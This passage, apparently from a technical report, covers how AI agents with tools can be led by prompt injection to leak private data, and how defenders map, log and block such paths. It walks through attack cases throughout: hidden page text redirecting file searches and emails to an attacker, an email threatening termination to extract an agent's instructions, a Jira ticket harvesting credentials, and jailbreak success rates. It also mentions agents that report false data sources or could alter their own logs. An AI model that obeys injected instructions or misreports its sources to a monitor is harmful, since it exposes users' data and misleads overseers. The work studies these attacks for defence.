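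Unlike the office assistant's data-flow diagram, a flow graph can leave out the model and connect the tools directly if we assume the model may copy anything it has read into any later call. Six tools can have up to 6 × 5 = 30 arrows between them. With the labels, an analyst looking for possible thefts needs to examine only the routes that bring untrusted text and private data together and then reach a sink.

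The assistant's nodes are:

- inbox: untrusted source and private source
- page fetching: untrusted source and sink
- notes: untrusted source and private source
- file search: private source
- mail: sink
- code with network access: sink

A store gets its labels from the sources whose data can flow into it, so the notes get theirs through the arrows from page fetching and file search.

### The office assistant's 27 combinations

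The earlier count of 27 combinations included shared files as one of the three entry points. Here the company has stopped outsiders from sharing or editing files, and the notes replace shared files as the third entry point. With three private sources and three exits, the total is still 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The table shows how many different tools each combination needs.

| Entry | Private data | Exit by mail | Exit by page fetch | Exit by code |
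|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Inbox | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inbox | Files | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inbox | Notes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Web page | Inbox | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Web page | Files | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Web page | Notes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Notes | Inbox | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Notes | Files | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Notes | Notes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Nine of the 27 combinations need only two tools. The inbox, page fetching and the notes have two labels each, and each appears in 15 combinations. Mail, code and file search have one label each, and each appears in nine. By this count, the inbox, page fetching and the notes are a bigger concern than mail and code, which a reviewer going by reputation would probably worry about most.

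The order of the first two steps doesn't matter. Whether the assistant reads a hostile page or opens a confidential file first, both are in the context when it makes its next call. A search that only covers routes starting with the untrusted source would therefore miss half of the possible orders for most combinations.

The graph also shows which combinations remain after a design change. In the company with separate research and office sessions, if neither can run code, only two combinations remain within a single session. Both start with the notes and end with mail, but one takes private data from the files and the other takes it from the notes themselves. The one that uses the files is the delayed attack in which a note planted on Monday redirected a contract summary on Thursday.

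### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis on 29 July 2025, shortly after the security company Snyk bought the firm. The method builds a flow graph of an agent's tools and looks for toxic flows, sequences that would cause a security violation if the agent carried them out. It shipped as part of the scanner MCP-scan, which Snyk now calls Agent Scan.

Invariant Labs argues that a proper analysis must consider every possible selection of tools (the power set), because an agent may use its tools in any combination. Six tools have 2⁶ = 64 selections, counting the empty one, and 20 tools have more than a million. Labels greatly reduce this work, because a theft needs at most three tools to fill the roles of entry, private source and exit. With 20 tools, there are at most 20³ = 8,000 ways to assign those roles, and most can be ruled out because the tools have the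 wrong labels.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow:

- A data leak flow needs an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink tool.
- A destructive flow needs an untrusted content tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.

A destructive flow doesn't have to involve private data. The earlier assistant that reads web pages and sends fraudulent mail in the user's name might qualify, but only if someone has labelled the mail tool as destructive.

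#### How the scanner labels tools

According to Snyk, the current scanner reads configuration files on the user's computer to find agents, skills and MCP servers. It connects to the servers, retrieves their tools' descriptions, and sends the names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. To get the descriptions from a server on the user's own machine, the scanner has to start it by running whatever command the configuration contains, so a careless scan could launch the program it was meant to assess. Snyk therefore asks for the user's consent and recommends a sandbox for servers the user doesn't trust.

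The labels come from AI classifiers and a labelled dataset, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). They are therefore judgements about what a tool does, based largely on text that the tool's supplier wrote. Snyk's related warnings about skills show how such judgements can vary. Snyk's *github-issues* (2026), an audit of a skill that reads comments on GitHub issues, scored the risk from untrusted content at 0.75. Its *debug* (2026), an audit of a skill that searches public issues and copies them into its prompts, scored that risk at 1.00. The difference may be reasonable, since the second skill deliberately collects public text, but both skills can bring a stranger's words into the context.

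#### Scores and runtime data

Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps, building the graph and then identifying and scoring the toxic flows. Neither Snyk Labs nor Invariant Labs gives a formula for the score in its announcement. A team can use the scores to sort warnings but has no basis for treating them as probabilities.

Both companies call the method hybrid because it can also use data from agents in production. Configuration files show which tools exist, but not what a folder currently contains or whether the notes now include text from the web. Runtime data can fill in these details and show which sequences the agent actually uses. The scanner doesn't store or log the contents of tool calls, so this data has to come from separate monitoring.

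Outside opinion is favourable but cautious. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) called the method promising but still in its early stages. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (April 2026) described it as a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but kept it in the "Assess" category, for things worth exploring. Neither assessment measures how many real paths the method finds.

### ATAG and logical attack graphs

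*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses formal logic to derive, step by step, what an attacker can reach, whereas toxic flow analysis works from labels and combinations. It extends MulVAL, a 2005 tool that finds attack paths through computer networks. MulVAL takes facts about a system and a set of rules, and applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions. It then draws a logical attack graph, which shows every conclusion and the facts that led to it.

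ATAG needs two kinds of facts. The first describes the application: which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the final output, which tools each agent has, which agents pass data to one another and through what channel, and which have contact with the outside world. The second describes weaknesses: which model each agent runs on, which attacks work against that model, and which safeguards the agent lacks.

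The facts about models come from a vulnerability database that the researchers created because no standard one existed for language models. Each record lists an attack, the exact model version, the technique, the tools involved and, if known, the success rate. One record covers an attack with a 64% success rate, in which a poisoned document made a version of Llama 3 leak data. At publication the database had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks.

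#### A derivation for the trip planner

The first test application uses three agents to plan holidays. A city agent interprets the user's request, a research agent gathers information from the web, and an itinerary agent writes the plan. All three run on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker adds to the request an instruction to favour a particular travel blog. The research agent opens the blog, whose hidden text recommends a place the attacker has chosen, and the itinerary agent includes that place in the plan.

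ATAG derives this result in three steps. In the version below, ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "therefore".

1. The city agent takes the user's input ∧ it does not clean that input ∧ its model is vulnerable to malicious links ⇒ **the city agent is open to prompt injection**.
2. The city agent is open to prompt injection ∧ it passes data to the research agent ∧ the research agent contacts the internet ∧ its model is vulnerable to malicious outside interactions ⇒ **the research agent is open to excessive agency**.
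3. The research agent is open to excessive agency ∧ it passes data to the itinerary agent ∧ the itinerary agent writes the final output ∧ its model is vulnerable to malicious retrieved content ⇒ **the itinerary agent is open to spreading misinformation**.

Each step's conclusion becomes a premise of the next step. If the city agent cleaned its input, the first step would fail, and so would the other two. A list of threats could include all three weaknesses without showing this dependence.

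#### The email responder

The second application answers email. An orchestrating agent delegates to a fetcher, a categoriser, a prioritiser and a drafter. The attacker knows nothing about this structure and starts by sending test emails. Only some get replies, which suggests that something filters them. The attacker then sends an email that threatens the agent with termination and asks for its instructions. The categoriser includes its own instructions in its output, and the drafter mails them to the attacker.

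With that knowledge, the attacker writes a second email that looks like an urgent work request and asks for recent messages with subjects such as "Confidential". The drafter searches the mailbox and replies with each message's sender, subject and opening words. ATAG's graph for this application leads to two harmful results, leaked instructions and leaked mail.

The rules for this case assume that an attack can begin only at the orchestrator, the agent that takes the user's input, although the attacker's text arrives by email through the fetcher. If the company started cleaning the user's requests, ATAG could no longer derive the first step, and both leaks would disappear from the graph. But the hostile email would still get through, unless the cleaning also covered the mail that the orchestrator passes along.

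#### What the cases establish

Gandhi and colleagues wrote one set of rules for a misinformation attack and another for a data leak, and their two cases match those rules closely. They conclude that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated. The cases show that this kind of logic can express attacks on several agents, but not that it would find an attack nobody had thought of. Testing that would require applying the rules to applications that the people who wrote them had not seen.

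ATAG also scores each path, mainly by multiplying the success rates of the attacks along it. If each of the trip planner's three attacks worked half the time, the path would score about 0.5³, or 12.5%, ignoring the weight ATAG gives each rule. This calculation treats the attacks as independent, but all three agents run on the same model, so wording that works on one may well work on the others, and the real chance of success could be much higher. Some records also have no success rate, including one for the researchers' own attack on the email responder.

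Toxic flow analysis assumes that the model may follow any injected instruction, whereas ATAG includes an attack only if its database has a record of that attack working on that model. A model released last month would have no records, so its ATAG graph would show no paths even though nobody had shown the model to be safe. The assumption in toxic flow analysis therefore seems better for planning defences.

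### Where the maps mislead

#### Paths that rarely or never happen

A flow graph includes more paths than the model usually takes, because it shows every tool the model could call next. The 27 combinations are possible thefts, and some would probably fail on every attempt, as one of Zhao and colleagues' ten tool chains did.

A map of possible paths should err on the side of reporting too many, but if every ordinary combination of mail, files and web pages triggers a warning, people will stop reading the warnings. Invariant Labs' scanner lets users whitelist a tool, which then appears in green even if the scan detects problems. An employee tired of warnings about the inbox could whitelist the inbox tool and also hide a serious path that nobody has examined.

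Researchers can reduce the excess by removing implausible arrows, as AgentRaft does with its call graph. This works for over-exposure in ordinary tasks, but it is riskier when there is an attacker, who may invent a reason for the agent to make a connection that no sensible task would need.

#### Connections nobody listed

A graph that leaves out a connection understates the danger. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity showed how a support ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, could make the code editor Cursor leak a developer's credentials. At some companies, anyone can create such a ticket by emailing the support address. The ticket contained instructions for the agent to look for "apples", defined as strings that begin the way many login tokens do, and never mentioned secrets.

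Snyk Labs admits that its scanner would have missed this path. At the time, the scanner examined only the MCP servers that users had installed, so it covered the tickets but not the tools built into Cursor that completed the theft. Snyk later added support for the built-in tools, but users have to turn it on with a separate option.

The office assistant's graph has a similar gap. If the application displays images in the assistant's replies, the display is a fourth exit, and the total rises from 27 to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. The display isn't a tool, so this exit doesn't appear in any tool description.

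#### Wrong labels

Labels can come from the tool's supplier, a classifier or an analyst, and each source introduces different errors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets suppliers annotate a tool with four hints about whether it only reads data, can make destructive changes, is safe to call repeatedly, and interacts with the outside world. MCP requires applications to treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Many servers provide no annotations, in which case each hint defaults to its riskier value.

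Even if a supplier honestly marks a page-fetching tool as read-only, the annotation can mislead, because an application might then run the tool without asking the user, although it is a sink. None of the four hints marks private data, and the hint about the outside world doesn't distinguish between bringing in strangers' text and sending data out, so an analyst can't build the assistant's flow graph from these hints alone. GitHub and OpenAI have helped draft new annotations for trust and sensitivity, but these were still proposals in March 2026.

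One wrong label can affect many paths:

| Mistake | Combinations found | Real combinations missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0 |
| Page fetching not labelled as a sink | 18 | 9 |
| Notes not labelled as an untrusted source | 18 | 9 |
| Notes not labelled at all | 12 | 15 |
| Notes not labelled as an untrusted source, with separate sessions | 0 | 2 |

The last mistake is numerically the smallest but probably the most dangerous. The company has redesigned the assistant to make it safer and the graph now shows no paths, but the attack through the planted note still works.

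In a logical attack graph, a spelling mistake can have the same effect. The facts that Gandhi and colleagues print for the trip planner use one name for the research agent when it receives data from the city agent and a shortened name when it contacts the internet. The software treats these as two different agents, so the printed facts never satisfy the second step of the derivation, and the path to the traveller disappears. The published graph shows the complete path, so the researchers presumably used consistent names when they ran the software. If they hadn't, the software would not have reported an error, because a missing fact and a safe system both produce a graph without the path.

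Testing can catch some wrong labels. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) presents a program that runs MCP servers in isolation, records which outside inputs reach the text they return to the model, and works out the capabilities that the tools declare. This would expose a tool that claims to do arithmetic but returns the contents of a file. Because the program checks what happens inside a tool, it can't show where the model will send the result.

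## Reconstructing paths from records of real runs

Records of real runs can show which paths in a flow graph an agent actually takes, and can reveal connections that nobody listed. A team can use these records to build a runtime graph of which components acted and what passed between them. After a leak, an investigator can use the same graph to trace the email that carried the data back to the text that prompted it.

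### From a log to a graph

Monitoring software commonly records a program's work as spans, which are timed records of single operations, such as one database query. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for these records, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines span types for invoking an agent, calling a model, running a tool and retrieving documents. A span can have a parent span, which records the larger operation it belongs to, and all the spans from one request make up a trace.

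Suppose the user types Dana's email address and asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest quote and email Dana a summary. Suppose also that an attacker has tampered with the supplier's price page.

| Step | Tool | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search inbox | Finds the supplier's email, which links to the price page |
| 2 | Fetch page | Returns the new price and a hidden instruction |
| 3 | Search files | Finds last year's contract, as the hidden instruction asked |
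| 4 | Send mail | Sends the contract prices to the attacker |
| 5 | Send mail | Sends the new price to Dana |

The trace has 12 spans: one for the agent's whole run, five for the tools, and six for the model calls that chose the tools and wrote the final reply. Software builds a graph by creating a node for each model call, agent, tool and memory. It links each model call to the agent that made it, the tools it called and the memories it read or changed.

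Drawing arrows between the steps is harder. Parent and child links don't help much, because the other 11 spans all have the same parent, the agent's run. The links show that the file search and the two emails belonged to one request, but not which email contained the contract prices.

The links are more informative when several agents share the work. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, recommends that the calling agent record each handoff and that the called agent record its steps under its own name. If an agent has no name in the log, its spans appear as "Unknown".

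A log may also lack the text needed to trace data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes it optional to record the messages to and from the model, which include the tools' arguments and results. It also advises against recording the list of available tools by default, because the list can be long. A team that keeps the default settings may therefore see that the assistant sent two emails but not what they said. This default is reasonable because the messages are likely to contain personal data, and a log that includes them is one more store of private data to protect.

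### Three meanings of an arrow

In a runtime graph, an arrow between two steps can mean that one happened after the other, that data passed between them, or that one caused the other. Readers can easily confuse these meanings.

| Meaning | Example from the trace | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Happened next | The email to Dana followed the email to the attacker | Timestamps |
| Data came from | The prices sent to the attacker came from the file search | A comparison of the texts, or a record of where each value came from |
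| Caused the decision | The hidden instruction led to the file search | A repeat of the step without the instruction |

The two emails came one right after the other, but neither contributed to the other. The price page caused the file search, although the contract contains nothing from the page.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents' records, recommends showing time order with a timestamp on each step instead of with arrows. It also recommends labelling each arrow to show whether the software logged the connection directly, someone inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. The agent's own account is the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

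To establish that one step caused another, a team has to replay the run with something removed or changed, or use a method that tracks the flow of information. More detailed logging isn't enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore advise a team with a limited budget to log individual steps and spend the rest on being able to replay runs, rather than on recording every word. Replays need to be repeated because a model's responses vary. If the assistant searched the files in nine of ten runs with the hidden instruction and in none of ten without it, the team could be fairly confident that the instruction caused the search.

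### AgentSeer

AgentSeer turns a log into two linked graphs. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) built it for *Mind the Gap*, a study of how a model's weaknesses change when the model works inside an agent. AgentSeer reads spans from MLflow, a tool for logging machine-learning systems, and treats each model call as one "action". The action graph shows the actions in order, and the component graph shows the agents, tools and memories they involved.

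AgentSeer's arrows run from each action to later ones, with labels for the memory in which information persisted. They help a reader see what information was available to an action, but they don't prove that the action used any of it.

The researchers tested a sales assistant for the shopping platform Shopify, made up of six agents. A main agent talked to the user, a manager wrote reports, and four specialists under the manager analysed revenue, products, strategy and orders. Their tools included web search, a code interpreter and a searchable knowledge base. Four user messages, chosen to involve every agent, tool and memory, produced 29 actions.

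All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The researchers picked 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard test set, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. They then ran three experiments:

1. **Attacking the bare model.** Another model rewrote each request for up to four rounds, using the target's replies to improve it. This succeeded for 15 of the 38 requests, or 39.47%. Nine of the successful prompts used role play and six appealed to authority.
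2. **Reusing those prompts in the agent.** The researchers added the 15 successful prompts to the context of each action. Success ranged from 13% to 87% by action, which corresponds to 2 and 13 of the 15 prompts. On average, prompts posing as a human message succeeded about 57% of the time, compared with 42% for those posing as the model's own message and 40% for tool results.
3. **Writing new prompts for the agent.** They took 15 of the 23 requests that had failed on the bare model and attacked again, this time giving the attacking model the full context of each action. Some of these requests now succeeded. The average success rate was 46% at actions that ended in a tool call and 37% at the others.

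A test of the bare model would have missed the successful attacks in the third experiment. It would also have exaggerated the risk from the reused prompts, which had all worked on the bare model, though many failed in the agent. The same model can therefore be much easier to attack at one step of its work than at another.

However, the third experiment favours the attacker against the agent. Each request had one series of four rounds against the bare model, but five rounds at each of 29 actions in the agent, or up to 145 rounds in all. The success rates at individual actions suggest that context matters, but a fairer comparison would give the attacker as many attempts against the bare model.

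It is also hard to say what makes an action vulnerable. Wicaksono and colleagues found no linear relationship between an action's vulnerability and the length of its context. They describe handoffs between agents as the riskiest operations, but the attack success rate at these ranged from 27% for the order analyst to 67% for the strategic analyst. Successful prompts lost 50–80% of their effectiveness on average when the researchers reused them in the same contexts. At one action, the success rate fell from 67% to 20% with a single retry.

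The study covers one system and one small model. The model was set to low reasoning effort, which may have weakened its refusals. The attacks were designed to make the model produce harmful text, not to steal data, so the 87% doesn't measure an attacker's chance of getting a file out through that action. A team can examine each action separately in the same way, but it would need to measure its own agent's rates.

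### Tracing each argument with Agent-Sentry

For data theft, it is useful to know where each part of a tool call came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a defence that tracks this with a provenance graph, a map of the origins of data. The nodes are the user's request and every tool call. An arrow runs from a source to a later call and is labelled with the name of the argument that the source supplied, such as the recipient of an email.

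One measurement from this graph is the untrusted hop depth, which counts how many untrusted tools in a row a value passed through. A value from the user or a trusted tool has a depth of 0. For a value from an untrusted tool,

depth = 1 + the greatest depth among the arguments of the call that returned it

If a value has several sources, its depth is the greatest of their depths. In the office assistant's trace, the inbox and web pages are untrusted, and the files are trusted because outsiders can't edit them.

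| Call | Argument | Source | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search inbox | Search term | User | 0 |
| Fetch page | Address | Inbox | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Search files | Search term | Page | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Email to attacker | Recipient | Page | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Email to attacker | Body | Files | 0 |
| Email to Dana | Recipient | User | 0 |
| Email to Dana | Body | Page | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as the sign of a "laundered" injection, one that reached the action through several untrusted tools. But here the legitimate email to Dana also has a depth of 2, because the supplier's email linked to the page with the price. Although the attacker's text prompted the file search, the stolen contract prices have a depth of 0, because the count stops at the first trusted tool. If an attacker put the instruction directly in the supplier's email, the depth would be only 1.

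Hop depth is therefore only one of 17 features that Agent-Sentry's classifier uses. Another is the share of a call's arguments that came from the user. That share is half for the email to Dana and zero for the email to the attacker, so it distinguishes the two emails, which hop depth can't do.

If the classifier is unsure about a call, Agent-Sentry checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and now come from a trusted source. If this check is inconclusive, a language model compares the call with the user's request. In one test, the same email address was a legitimate recipient in some tasks and chosen by the attacker in others. A fixed list of approved addresses would get one of these cases wrong, but checking where the address came from helps to tell them apart.

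The results depend heavily on which runs the system has learned from. AgentDojo and AgentDyn, shown in the table, are existing sets of tasks for testing agents against injection.

| Test tasks | Version | What it learned from | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | Trained classifier | Other runs from the same set | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Trained classifier | The researchers' own set | 64.4% | 90.9% |
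| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Fixed rules | Other runs from the same set | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Fixed rules | The same runs used in the test | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, where the rules had been derived using every test run. The researchers chose this setting to match competing defences whose policies also cover the whole benchmark. For a company, the 64.4% is a better warning of what may happen when employees start giving the agent new kinds of work.

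Agent-Sentry asks the agent for the source of each argument. It adds a field to each tool call for the source and another for whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value, then removes both fields before the tool runs. An agent that obeys an attacker might report a false source, so the software also searches earlier untrusted results for the exact value. This catches an agent that claims the user supplied an address when it appears on the attacker's page, but it can miss a value that the agent has reworded.

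### Paraphrase and over-marking

A monitor can track data flows more reliably in ordinary software than through a language model. In taint tracking, the monitor marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows the mark as the program copies the data through memory. When a language model reads a page and writes new text, no comparable record shows which words of the page produced which words of the output.

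A cautious monitor could mark everything the model writes after it has read something untrusted. In the office assistant's trace, the first step reads the inbox, so the monitor would mark all four later calls, including the email to Dana. Since most of the assistant's work starts with the inbox, the monitor would mark nearly everything the assistant does. Researchers call this spread of marks label creep.

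A monitor that looks only for exact copies has the opposite problem. It would be fairly good at detecting the attacker's address, which must arrive intact to be useful, although a page could spell it out in a form for the model to reassemble. It would be much worse at detecting the stolen data. Suppose the assistant tells the attacker that the new price is 8% above last year's. No figure from the contract appears in the email, but the attacker knows the new price from the page and can calculate the old one.

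Cases between these extremes require a judgement about meaning. A monitor that accepts a loose resemblance flags texts that only share a topic, while one that requires a close resemblance misses heavy rewording.

### NeuroTaint's three flows

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, attempt this judgement with NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after a run. It looks for three kinds of flow from an untrusted source to a sink:

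- **Copied content.** Material from the source appears in the sink, perhaps in different words. In one test case, a hidden instruction on a web page makes a research agent describe a confidential patient record in a memo without quoting it.
- **Influence on a decision.** The source changes what the agent does, though its text doesn't appear in the sink. In another case, a search result sets out a false company procedure, and the agent sends its research to an outside address instead of running code as usual.
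- **Reuse across sessions.** The agent saves material in one session and uses it in another. In the test case, it stores a financial forecast and puts the figures in a report three days later.

NeuroTaint follows the third kind of flow by saving origin labels with the stored text and restoring them when the agent retrieves it. This is the same idea as labelling a note's origin, discussed earlier for memory attacks, but used here to investigate past runs.

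To detect copied content, NeuroTaint adds a random string to each source's output and checks whether the string reaches the sink. It then looks for shared character sequences, and next compares embeddings to find similar meanings. Finally, it compares the sink with small pieces of the source, because one hostile paragraph may have little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.

If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint applies a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as a statement that the search found no relevant information, and checks whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, it reports that the source influenced the decision. This test could connect the price page to the file search in the office assistant's trace, where text matching might find little.

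However, NeuroTaint gives a language model both versions of the history and has it predict what the agent would have done, instead of running the agent again. This takes less computation than a replay, but the result is an informed guess about the cause, and the confidence score is also the model's estimate.

#### How well it works

To test NeuroTaint, the researchers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow from source to sink. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a defence that labels data and enforces rules about where it may go. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real flows that the method finds:

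F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

FIDES did worse here than a program that flags every scenario, which would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. This result reflects the design of the comparison as much as it reflects FIDES, because the researchers built the benchmark around the three flows that NeuroTaint looks for, while FIDES is meant to enforce rules during a run. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the researchers set FIDES up. On two older benchmarks that score unsafe actions, FIDES and NeuroTaint scored almost the same.

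NeuroTaint makes errors because meaning is hard to judge. In ten of its 13 misses, rewording or storage had changed the text too much, and the other three involved influence on a decision. Most false alarms came from scenarios where the output shared a topic with the source or contained information the model already had.

The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger model stopping some attacks before they reached a sink. The benchmark labels a scenario by what should happen, so a run in which the agent refuses still counts as a missed flow. The lower recall therefore reflects both flows that NeuroTaint missed and attacks that the agent stopped, so a team can't use it to estimate how many real leaks NeuroTaint would miss with a newer model.

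### When the model that draws the graph is misled

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, raise an objection to using a language model to draw a graph from a log. The model has to read the attacker's text in the log, and that text can mislead it just as it misled the agent. The model might record that the user supplied an address that really came from the price page, and the graph would then make the theft look legitimate.

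Their defence, AuthGraph, allows for this by adding a second graph for comparison. The first graph records what the agent did, including any false attributions. A separate model draws the second, which sets out what the agent should do, using only the user's request and the list of tools. Because that model doesn't see any emails, pages or other tool results, an attacker who controls only those can't influence its plan.

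In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and update the calendar. A hotel listing contains a false flight code and an instruction to open a web page. AuthGraph checks the agent's calls against the plan:

1. The agent tries to open the page. The plan doesn't include this, and a model judges that it has nothing to do with the booking, so AuthGraph blocks it.
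2. The agent tries to book the false flight. Booking a flight is in the plan, but the plan says the flight code must come from the flight search.
3. AuthGraph looks for the code in the original results of that search, not in the graph's summary of them. The code isn't there, so AuthGraph blocks the booking.

Checking the original results is the main protection against a graph with false arrows, because a false arrow doesn't change what the flight search returned. For the office assistant, the plan could require every recipient to come from the user's request. Dana's address would pass and the attacker's would fail, even if the page had caused the assistant to report a false source for it.

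On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%. These are good results, though GPT-4o is an old model and the paper reports no tests against attackers who adapted to AuthGraph.

The defence also has several gaps. If an attacker corrupts the flight search, a false code comes from the approved source and passes the check. If the user tells the agent to do whatever an email asks, the planning model has to read the email, so AuthGraph can only limit which tools the agent may use. Wang, Li and Tian acknowledge both cases and add that AuthGraph doesn't cover teams of agents.

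They also assume that attackers can't alter tool descriptions. A poisoned MCP server breaks this assumption, because the planning model reads the server's description while building the supposedly clean graph. The checks also rely partly on a model. If AuthGraph can't find an exact match for a value, it uses a model to decide, and that model may have to read untrusted text.

### Paths and components missing from the log

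A runtime graph covers only recorded runs. The office assistant's flow graph has 27 combinations of untrusted text, private data and exit. When the assistant sent its two emails, it had already read untrusted text from the inbox and the page, and private data from the inbox and the files, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations with mail as the exit. When it fetched the page, it had read only the inbox, which adds one combination with the fetch as the exit. The trace covers five of the 27 combinations and is no evidence that the other 22 are safe.

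Recorded runs can use every component and still miss possible paths. AgentSeer's four messages involved every agent, tool and memory in the sales assistant, but 29 actions can include only a small share of the possible orders and combinations. Some paths may also appear only under unusual conditions, such as when a missing file makes an agent search for passwords.

The graph also omits components that produce no spans. For example, if data leaks through an image in the assistant's reply, a log of the agent's model and tool calls ends with an ordinary reply. Agent-Sentry excludes attacks that affect only the agent's text, because they involve no tool call to check. For the Copilot attack in which a background service followed the attacker's link, an investigator would need that service's records and a way to match them to the conversation.

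A log can also be wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no reports that the monitoring systems they reviewed protect their records against later changes. If an agent can write to its own log, an arrow may be missing only because the agent removed the record.

Comparing the runtime graph with the flow graph makes both more useful. An arrow that appears only in the flow graph may be impossible in practice, or nobody may have tried it yet, so the team should keep it until a test shows which is true. An arrow that appears only in the runtime graph is more urgent, because it reveals a connection that the designers missed. One example is the connection through OpenAI's package service, which agents used as a message board.

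## Choosing what a red team tests first

Even after comparing the two graphs, a red team usually has more paths than it can test. The office assistant's 27 combinations are manageable, but many agents have far more tools. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gave agents 914 tools from 30 services, including Gmail, Jira and Stripe. Allowing repeats, those tools can form 835,396 ordered pairs and about 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences of five, which would take about 20 million years to test at one sequence per second.

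### Scoring a path

A theft by injection can fail at three points. The attacker's text may never reach the model's context, the model may not obey it, or the data may not get out. A simple score multiplies the chance of passing each point by the harm that follows:

score = P(reach) × P(obey) × P(exit) × harm

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so P(exit) is the probability that data gets out once the model has obeyed. The result is the expected harm from one attempt.

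The figures below are invented to show how the ranking works. Harm is in thousands of dollars.

| Path | Reach | Obey | Exit | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stranger's email, company files, outgoing mail | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.18 |
| B: supplier's web page, company files, requested address | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.095 |
| C: stranger's email, database password in the sandbox, sandbox's network | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.54 |

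Path A has an exit chance of 0.5 because the user has to approve messages to strangers and, in this example, approves half of them. Path B has a low chance of reach because the assistant has to open the attacker's page first.

Path C ranks first, although only about one in 1,850 attempts on it succeeds, compared with one in 111 for path A. Its rank depends on the 0.001 estimate, which is little more than a guess. If the true figure were 0.0001, path C's score would fall to 0.054 and it would rank last.

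Measuring such a small chance takes many attempts. If *n* independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

The exit is much easier to check. An engineer can run a short program in the sandbox and see whether it reaches an outside server. If it can't, path C's score is zero however the model behaves, though the password could still leave by a separate path, email. A team should start with the parts that ordinary software controls, such as network access and permissions, because those tests take minutes and give definite answers.

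Published attack success rates can give a first guess at P(obey), but they don't transfer well between settings. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, a 75-fold difference. AgentSeer found large differences even between steps of the same agent's work.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 2% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, over 100 attempts.

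This figure can be too high because it assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose the agent obeys 4% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, so that the average is 2%. After 100 attempts on one task, the chance of at least one success is 98% in the first half and zero in the second, an average of 49%. Something like this probably happened in the older test of Claude Opus 4.5 that The Decoder reported. The success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, which would give 99% for a hundred independent attempts, but the measured figure was 63%.

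The figure can also be too low, because attackers learn from failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The first attempt used a fixed injection, which the attacker then revised in response to the agent. The table compares four of the results with those expected from the first attempt if attempts were independent.

| Model | First attempt | Predicted for 64 attempts | Measured within 64 attempts |
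|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

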